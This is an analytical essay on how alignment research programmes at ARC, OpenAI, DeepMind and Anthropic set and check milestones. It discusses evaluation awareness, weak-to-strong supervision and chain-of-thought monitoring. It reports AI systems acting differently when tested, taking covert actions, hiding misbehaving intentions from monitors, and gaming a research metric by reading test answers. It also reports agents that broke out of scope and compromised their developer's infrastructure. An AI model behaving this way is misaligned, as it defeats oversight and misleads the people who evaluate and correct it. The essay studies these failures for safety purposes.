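ARC's next big idea was the heuristic argument, an estimate that falls short of proof and is typically reached by assuming that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. ARC described formalising this presumption as central to its approach to ELK. If researchers could explain why a model does well in training, they might notice when it produces a good-looking result for a different reason, as when someone has tampered with the vault's camera. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

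That part of the programme has stalled. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher giving his own views reported that nobody had turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was mostly "on the back burner". A visitor recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on current models.

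Meanwhile ARC had begun working on a more tractable question, how to estimate the chance of a failure too rare to show up in testing. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. According to FAR.AI's *Low probability estimation*, his team compared methods on small language models with one to four layers. The methods that examined the models' internals did better than plain random sampling but worse than sophisticated methods that treated the models as black boxes. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

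This was a setback for the idea that understanding a network's internal structure gives better estimates. The repaired programme did predict something new, which is what Lakatos would have asked of it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimate based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling with about the same amount of computation.

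Knowing a network's structure could make the chance of a rare catastrophe much easier to estimate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling outputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the chance of each condition separately takes about 3 million.

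To state the principle, write M for a network's architecture, θ for its internal numbers, x for a random input and c for a randomly chosen question about the network's behaviour. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ a short explanation π, such that for any tolerance ε

average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − E(M | c)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var(M | c)

where E(M | c) and Var(M | c) are the mean and variance of the network's output over x. The estimator may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples, so the bar is exactly as high as sampling sets it. The random question c is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the "explanation" could simply be the answer.

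G must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G must derive its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a simple structural argument puts the average output at 0, but checking 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 for large n, unless someone supplied a reason why the output is always 1. Such caution seems absurd for most purposes, but it is useful for a model that might behave well only when somebody is checking.

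ARC acknowledged that it previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". The new principle gave it one, and anyone able to check a proof or run the code can apply it. The results so far cover increasingly complicated cases:

- ARC can estimate the chance that a random direction falls on the right side of every one of a set of random planes. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for random logic formulas and matrices.
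- *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. The method tracks means, variances and higher-order correlations from one layer to the next. The theorem holds on average over random weights, as the width of the network tends to infinity.
- For two-layer networks in which only the second layer has had any training, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress in 2025.

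ARC has since opened the second problem to competitors, offering at least $100,000 in later rounds for better algorithms (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

Beating sampling on random networks was worth doing, because failure even there would have been strong evidence against the theory. But a random network has learned nothing, so the explanation π "might as well be empty", as ARC pointed out. The result therefore tests the estimator but not whether anyone can find explanations of learned behaviour, which is harder and is what alignment needs.

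### What would make ARC stop

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back as executive director, Christiano described two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gave less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a trained network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network was. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers redundant. Those goals are to explain models trained on real-world data automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot.

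Christiano called this a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thought that if it failed, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This is much closer to a stopping rule than MIRI's unpublished "feats", but he did not say which result by then would count as failure.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a more specific warning sign. ARC had not fully understood a single non-trivial example of turning a network's learned structure into something its estimators can use. The researcher wrote that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". This would be a checkable milestone if it included a number of examples and a date. According to the same essay, ARC has spent very little time on real-world data or on deciding what behaviour to train towards, and it cannot test methods for deciding that behaviour for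 years.

Critics doubt that the missing step is possible. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a series of posts on obstacles to the agenda. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one reader defended the agenda by arguing that similar objections would once have applied to neural networks. It must have seemed doubtful that they could compress many separate facts, such as apples falling and pears falling, into a general rule, yet they learned to do it. The analogy is a reason to try, but it doesn't give a date by which the agenda should produce results.

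### Wentworth's plan

John Wentworth was even more skeptical of near-term tests in *The Plan* (2021), an independent agenda published the same month as the ELK report. He argued that success on measurable proxies for alignment would not bring anyone much closer to alignment itself, and compared working on them to trying to reach the moon by building gliders that fly further and further. He still expected engineering to help in another way, as failed attempts to build amplifiers had helped physicists understand semiconductors.

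In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth hoped to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use that understanding to build reliable interpretability tools, look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, and redirect the AI's own search process towards it. He said he did not really aim to make this particular plan happen. He considers many possible paths and works on bottlenecks common to them.

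The plan depends partly on a hypothesis about natural abstractions, which holds that many different minds form much the same concepts when they learn from the same environment. If so, an advanced AI would probably have something like our concept of a diamond, and ARC's ontology mismatch would be rare. Researchers can look for this convergence in existing networks, so the hypothesis could support real milestones, such as a stated degree of agreement between the concepts of differently trained models.

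The public updates let readers compare the plan with events, though the comparison is mostly inconclusive. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports that the plan has not changed much in several years and that its first step is still to sort out the confusions. One later event is relevant to his view of near-term measures. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported that their safety team at Google DeepMind had tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, on a range of practical tasks, with mostly negative results.

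Someone who shares Wentworth's view could say that the tools failed because they had no theory behind them. DeepMind drew nearly the opposite lesson and now measures interpretability progress with proxy tasks, which Wentworth distrusts. Both sides could have expected the failure, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them. A better test would be a task on which only one approach should succeed.

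### Does early evidence carry over?

The strongest challenge to every milestone in a roadmap is that the system that matters will differ in kind from any that can be tested. This is the core of Yudkowsky's argument about the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*: developers cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize control, since a failure there could be fatal, so they must train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour survives in dangerous ones. Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most research plans don't address the central difficulty. He expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment would.

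A model too weak to overpower its developers has never faced the choice that a stronger one will face, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would choose. Christiano and colleagues also took this problem seriously, fearing that a strategy that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, and that clear warnings might come only when the danger was very close.

Christiano nevertheless rejected the strongest version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they could still learn from experiments before then. Researchers can study toy versions of alignment failures, work towards standards of interpretability that they cannot yet meet, and attack open theoretical questions. He thought the lack of forced feedback added much more difficulty to the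 institutional problem than to the scientific one, because nothing stops a company from building a dangerous system before it has done this work. In terms of the five questions, he worried more about what happens after a missed milestone than about whether milestones can exist.

The case for early evidence has grown stronger since. Shah and Farquhar wrote that their team used to avoid work on current Gemini models partly because it seemed a poor analogy for future risks. They now think current models are probably similar enough that progress on them will transfer directly to the models that will substantially speed up AI research. On this view, a milestone reached today has to carry over to the next few generations of models, which can then help align their successors, even if it doesn't predict how a superintelligence will behave.

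In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano judged that his 2016 description of transformative AI matched the systems of 2026 well, and he expected the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those since 2016. He saw nothing conceptually surprising between a model that, to earn reward, tries to hack into Hugging Face (a website that hosts AI models) and one that would try to take over the US government. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

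Continuity from one generation to the next gives less assurance than it appears to. If each of ten handovers independently had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the whole chain would have only about a 60% chance. ARC had also found a counterexample to a similar proposal during the prize contest. Some entrants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that each reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. ARC replied that a predictor might start modelling the world in a fundamentally different way. An honest reporter would then need a whole new translator, and imitating human beliefs could take a smaller update than that.

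People also disagree about whether existing methods work now. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that a recent wave of cybersecurity incidents had involved all the leading models at roughly similar rates, although their developers had invested very differently in alignment techniques. If that is right, the comparison is a crude test of those techniques, and the result is discouraging. Christiano had replied to an earlier question that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Avoiding that outcome is a much lower bar than good behaviour.

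The objection seems too strong when applied to all early evidence. A method that fails on weak models is unlikely to work on smarter ones, and many of the failures already visible are plausible early forms of the dangerous ones. The objection is most convincing when a model has a reason to behave differently in the test.

### Models that recognise tests

By 2025 this was a practical problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92.

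Another study found that recognising a test changes how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and they took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this awareness and more when they reduced it. The drop would be an impressive milestone if the researchers had been able to rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

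Those models were from 2025. *Returning to ARC* describes AI systems in 2026 as "already fully aware that they are being evaluated". Such awareness can also make a model look worse, so a bad result can mislead as well as a good one. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it treated the exercise as a test of strategic ability.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of this problem. Suppose an approach has a 30% prior chance of working, and an aligned model passes a behavioural test 95% of the time. A misaligned model passes 10% of the time if it misbehaves openly and 90% of the time if it conceals its misalignment.

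| If the approach fails, how often does the model conceal it? | Diagnostic value of a pass | Chance the approach works after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.5 | 80% |
| Half the time | 1.9 | 45% |
| Always | 1.06 | 31% |

Repeating the test adds little evidence. In the middle row, a second independent pass raises the estimate only from 45% to 49%, because the first pass has already ruled out most cases of open misbehaviour. The remaining possibilities are mainly an aligned model and a concealing one, which the test barely distinguishes. A company could therefore report a long series of passes in good faith and learn almost nothing after the first.

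Several sorts of milestone at least partly avoid the problem. Proofs and paper counterexamples involve no model that could be fooled, so ARC's game and its sampling benchmark avoid it entirely, though their relevance to real systems is less certain. Tests on model organisms, which are models with flaws planted by researchers, show whether a detection method finds a known flaw. A developer can also test its safeguards by assuming the model is hostile and measuring how often a monitor catches deliberate attempts to evade it. Christiano expects this to stop working eventually, once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out.

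DeepMind has worked on two further options. One is to measure whether a model can deceive, for instance whether it can complete a difficult task while hiding its reasoning from a monitor. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed at hard tasks, so a monitor can read it. A model that cannot evade the monitor is safer whatever its motives, but the developer has to be confident that the model was really trying to evade it.

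The other is a honeypot, a situation that offers the model a chance to misbehave. DeepMind builds these from real deployment situations, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. Shah and Farquhar guess that honeypots are unlikely to catch very competent schemers but may catch early ones. Sabotage in such a test would be strong evidence of misalignment, since they designed it so that an aligned model would be unlikely to commit sabotage. Finding no sabotage would be much weaker evidence of alignment, and would become weaker still as models got better at telling honeypots from ordinary work.

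## OpenAI's dated goals, 2022 to 2026

If each generation of AI can help align a slightly stronger successor, people may never have to align a vastly superhuman system by themselves. OpenAI built its strategy on this idea in August 2022. It later set a deadline for solving alignment, and then dates for building the AI researcher that was supposed to help.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) was written by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. It has three pillars:

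- train AI systems with human feedback, so that they learn to produce the outputs people prefer
- train AI systems to help people evaluate work that is too hard to judge unaided
- train AI systems to do alignment research

The third pillar relied on the belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. If so, people could review the AI systems' output and leave most of the other work to the systems.

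Leike, Schulman and Wu reported some encouraging measurements, such as people finding 50% more flaws on average in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. They also described ways the plan could fail. For example, the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it is aligned first, in which case the plan offers little help. But they gave no dates and named no result that would count against the approach. OpenAI could have tested its belief about evaluation by planting errors in alignment papers and counting how many the reviewers found with AI help.

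The January 2023 essay *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* compared the plan with a management checklist under which goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. It argued that OpenAI gave no criteria for moving from one phase to the next, and that outsiders could not tell whether the plan was on track. A commenter replied that OpenAI might be sharing an early version that it meant to sharpen. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI disagreed with the approach but strongly supported the decision to publish the plan, according to their colleague Rob Bensinger, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

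### Four years and a fifth of the compute

OpenAI added a deadline in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. The team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work.

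The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of compute to run it and align stronger systems. OpenAI named three steps towards that first researcher:

1. Develop a training method that still works when people cannot judge the results themselves. This would combine scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate other AI, with research on how models carry what they learn over to unsupervised tasks.
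2. Validate the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the techniques detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

The third step is the closest to a checkable milestone. With a few numbers added, it would resemble the test in which an outside laboratory plants hidden goals in twenty of forty models. OpenAI did not say how many misaligned models it would train, what share its techniques had to detect, or when. It put no date on the other two steps either, so a reader in July 2025, halfway to the deadline, had nothing to compare the team's progress with. OpenAI said it planned to share more of its roadmap later, but it does not appear to have published one before it disbanded the team ten months after the announcement.

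According to a footnote, OpenAI will consider the problem solved only if it can persuade other machine learning and safety researchers that it is. This is better than relying on its own judgment, but those researchers number in the thousands, have no procedure for reaching a verdict, and disagree about whether current methods work on current models.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

The team published its best-known experiment in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a way to study the supervision of superhuman models before any existed. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model and measured how well it could teach a much larger one:

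1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

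PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model gets 75% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 85%. PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (85 − 60) = 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. A large model that does no better than the small model scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than the small model gets a negative score.

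The large model might simply copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped that it had already learned the task in its original training, so that even flawed labels would be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. This resembles ARC's SmartVault problem. A model that copies its teacher's errors corresponds to the human simulator, and one that works out the right answer corresponds to the direct translator.

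The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose original training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. The student outperformed its teacher in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR from simply training on the weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
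| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to produce the same conversations, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that favours the student's own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's label, which makes the student less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit those mistakes. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which nobody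 would have for a superhuman model.

Scores were lowest for predicting people's preferences, the task most like real alignment work, since developers use such predictions as the reward when they train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The chess method is relevant to OpenAI's larger plan because it works like a chain of models that each align the next. Taking several small steps helped a lot in chess, only slightly in early language experiments, and not at all with preferences.

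Even these results are probably too optimistic, because the experiments differ from the real problem in two ways. Larger student models copied fewer of their small teacher's errors, but a superhuman model trained on human writing would be very good at predicting human errors and might easily copy them. The students' training data also probably included people discussing similar tasks, which made the relevant knowledge easy to elicit. Superhuman knowledge would be harder to elicit because no human could have written it down for a model to train on.

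PGR still has much of what a milestone needs. It is a number that measures an outcome, and anyone with suitable models can compute it because OpenAI released its code. However, Burns and colleagues did not set a target PGR or a deadline for reaching one. They thought benchmark scores alone could never justify the trust that superhuman systems require, and that researchers would also need to know exactly when and why a method works. They suggested follow-up experiments, such as having children aged about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, or checking whether a preference model with a high PGR stays accurate when reinforcement learning optimises against it.

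PGR is also unreliable when the weak score and the ceiling are close. If the weak score is 83%, the ceiling is 85% and the student gets 84.2%, PGR is again 0.6. On a test of 1,000 questions, the student would have only 12 more correct answers than its teacher, which could easily be luck. A milestone based on PGR would need a minimum gap between the weak score and the ceiling as well as a minimum PGR.

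### What later researchers did with the measure

Researchers kept using PGR after the team had gone. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three training runs and the same formula. In other 2025 papers, researchers studied why the method works and when it stops working.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student model that gets 60% right can learn from a teacher that gets 70% right and end up at 75%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model knows things the other does not. If so, the gain depends on how different the two models are and how capable the student is. An experiment with two AI models may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model would gain from a human teacher, whose knowledge overlaps with the model's in other ways.

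The gains can also disappear on unfamiliar inputs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers whose teacher had to label images unlike its training data. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its teacher, so PGR was negative. Like the teacher, people supervising superhuman systems would often have to label cases unlike any they had learned to judge.

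More data may not fix this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) found that, within its mathematical framework, training on weak labels does not produce a consistent estimator, so the student model's answers need not converge on the truth however many labels it gets.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research ways to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. Jan Leike, who had joined Anthropic by then, was one of the researchers. Two of the team had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

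Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the agents' methods carried over to mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved results by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspected their simple set-up was the reason, and they tried only one idea.

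The agents also found ways to raise PGR without learning anything from the weak teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it. Another ran code against tests and read off the answers. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but the entries show that a method can recover most of the gap without solving the problem of weak supervision.

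A milestone with a number, a date and public code for checking it can still be too narrow. Suppose OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it would reach a PGR of 0.9 on a preference task by July 2027. Wen and colleagues' agents would have met that goal more than a year early, but only on two small models, and the result did not carry over when the team tried it at production scale. A better milestone would have required the same method to work on several unfamiliar tasks and on a production model.

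In August 2026, Anthropic replaced PGR with a related measure, the share of the "safety gap" closed. It is a method's improvement on a set of safety benchmarks, divided by the distance from the model's original score to a perfect one. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

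That trial comes closer to OpenAI's 2022 vision than the original experiment did, since a weaker AI did the research needed to align a stronger one. The measure now depends on benchmarks instead of a ceiling found by training, so a perfect score would mean only that the benchmarks could detect nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that there may be no benchmark for rare or newly emerged failures, and that it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

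### The compute that never arrived

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), in *Fortune*, reported that the team of about 25 people never came close to receiving the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra processors. Kahn relied on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

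One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20% in OpenAI's compute pledge. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years and still said it was on schedule. OpenAI had also written that many teams would contribute to the goal, so it could have counted their work towards the pledge. A table of the hours of processor time due each quarter would have removed most of this ambiguity.

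The sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This makes it hard to judge the research plan by its outcome, because even a sound plan could have stalled for lack of processors. If the pledge had been precise, outsiders could at least have known early on that the plan lacked the processors it needed.

The four-year deadline has not arrived yet. OpenAI's two long posts on automated research and alignment from September 2026 do not mention it.

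### The automated research intern

OpenAI announced new dates in October 2025. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, presented plans for an AI with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026. According to The Decoder, the intern was supposed to speed up human research significantly, and a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects would follow by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction", but OpenAI did not name a test that a system would have to pass to count as an intern.

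Under the 2023 plan, an automated alignment researcher would help solve the core problems by July 2027, the end of Superalignment's four years. If the new schedule is right, a comparable system would not arrive until the second date, eight months after that deadline.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had met the first goal "according to our measurements". The post defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" when people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that the announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another misalignment incident.

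OpenAI supported its claim with several kinds of evidence:

- By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or nearly 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Before June, total agent time had been less than human time.
- The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices.
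- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025.
- Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty.
- In the previous six months, over half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had still needed at least one human intervention.

Most of these figures measure activity. An agent that runs for 25 hours may produce a useful result, repeat another agent's work or fail. OpenAI warned that such measures are "hard to interpret" and that available compute had also grown a lot, which could explain some of the extra experiments. The success rates are more relevant, but OpenAI did not say what rate would have counted as failing. The intervention figure covers tasks of up to eight hours, while the definition includes work that would take a few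 days.

OpenAI also graded the results itself, using its own AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and its success figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". The claim is still believable. Before the deadline, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. The definition also allows for human direction, so the interventions do not contradict the claim.

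A reader in October 2025 could not have said what evidence would show that OpenAI had missed the intern goal. OpenAI could have fixed this by giving an outside examiner a hundred past research tasks and agreeing on a pass rate and a limit on human help. It now has part of this, in the form of definitions and measures that it could freeze before March 2028. An agreed test matters even more for the higher goal, a fully autonomous researcher, because somebody will have to decide how much human help to allow if the system still needs people to choose its projects and rescue its experiments.

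Reaching the intern goal is progress in capability. It advances OpenAI's theory of change because, as OpenAI wrote, an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". But the theory also requires that people can trust that researcher's work, particularly when it helps build its own successor. OpenAI calls this process recursive self-improvement and says it does not yet know how to take it all the way safely.

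OpenAI's September posts set no comparable dated outcome goal for alignment, although Anthropic had published dated safety goals by then. A matching goal would not need a calendar date. OpenAI could promise, for example, not to let an automated researcher work on its successor without step-by-step approval until monitors catch 95% of the sabotage that an outside team has planted in its research code. This promise would also automatically slow the capability schedule if alignment fell behind, which none of the current goals do.

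### A warning sign without a pass mark

OpenAI's main way of checking whether its alignment methods work is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that a second model could catch misconduct, such as tampering with tests in coding tasks, by reading this reasoning. It described the method as perhaps "one of few tools" for overseeing superhuman models. It also reported that when the researchers penalised the model in training for thoughts about misbehaving, the model mostly went on misbehaving but hid its intentions. OpenAI therefore tries to train models on their results but not on their reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to disguise it.

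In December 2025 OpenAI introduced a set of evaluations, described in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. In the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed three kinds of test and a common metric, and warned that monitorability might be fragile as training methods change and models grow. In a post on whether models can deliberately control their reasoning, OpenAI still found that reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this could change.

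It did change. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had been OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how models generalise, and that its evaluations showed its ability to rely on it "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people or other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning it leaves alone.
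- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning at all, which leaves a monitor less to read.

This is an unusually frank report from a chief scientist about his own company's main method. It also complicates his claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, because the evidence for that claim is weaker the less OpenAI can rely on reading a model's reasoning.

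This warning describes something OpenAI observed, and the December metric gave the company a way to measure it. But it falls short of a milestone because OpenAI published no level below which it would stop relying on the method or stop training, so the decline did not count as a failure. Suppose, hypothetically, that monitors catch 95% of planted misbehaviour in one generation of models, then 90%, 84% and 77% in the next three. Each drop looks tolerable compared with the previous figure. If OpenAI had set a floor of 85% in advance, the third model would clearly have failed, and the company would have had to act or explain why not.

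A company that must keep its monitorability score above a floor of 85% may be tempted to train the reasoning to look readable, which would make the score less informative. The 2025 experiment illustrates this danger. The company could reduce the risk by promising not to train on the test or anything like it, and by letting outsiders run the final measurement.

Pachocki hopes to repair the method by studying how different training objectives interact, and by combining monitors that read the model's reasoning with monitors that use its internal activity. This repair would be progressive by Lakatos's standard if OpenAI predicted how much it would improve monitoring on a later model and the prediction came true. Pachocki made no such prediction, though OpenAI has a metric he could have used to make one.

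OpenAI reacted much more decisively to an abrupt warning. In 2026 its agents took out-of-scope actions in an incident involving Hugging Face. Pachocki wrote that the agents respected the boundary against manipulating people but crossed others. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a computing service it uses for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its defences and extended its monitoring.

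The pause was a real consequence, but OpenAI's disclosures show its limits. Some other work resumed under tighter controls during the pause, and most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6 was meant to test the safety and security improvements. On August 7, early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities triggered further restrictions under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that compute freed by a restriction will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Judging whether a pause slows a company down therefore requires looking at its total compute as well as the paused model.

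A well-aligned agent would very rarely break into its own developer's infrastructure, so the incident was strong evidence of a problem, even without a pass mark. OpenAI acted on that evidence.

The lack of a passing standard matters more when OpenAI wants to restart training. OpenAI says it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", but has not specified how much would be enough. Outsiders can see that training resumed after two weeks, but they have no published standard for judging whether the models were ready.

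### The case for iterating

OpenAI has argued since 2022 that researchers learn what works by trying to align capable systems and seeing where their techniques fail. After Leike resigned, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman defended the same approach, according to Kahn. They called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing.

Pachocki's version is the most developed. He thinks the central difficulty in alignment is generalisation, or how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. A schedule for alignment would therefore depend on discoveries that nobody knows how to make yet.

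He also argues that concrete progress on alignment has usually come with general progress in AI. Human feedback was key to training the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when OpenAI developed models that reason in words. Someone writing an alignment schedule in 2020 could hardly have included a date for chain-of-thought monitoring. A detailed four-year plan might have kept researchers working on worse ideas because those ideas were in the plan.

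Pachocki wrote that confidence in safety must constrain the scaling of AI systems, and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He wants companies to build safety cases step by step. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. He also wants today's voluntary commitments to become widely mandated safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

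This is a good argument against fixed dates for alignment. A deadline can pressure a team to declare success, and research seldom finishes on time. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for its own four-year deadline before the deadline arrived. But the argument is much weaker against setting pass marks in advance. A team that iterates still has to decide after each experiment whether the method worked. Before the next experiment, it can publish the standard it will use, even without knowing when it will meet that standard. Pachocki's safety bars would require somebody to choose such standards.

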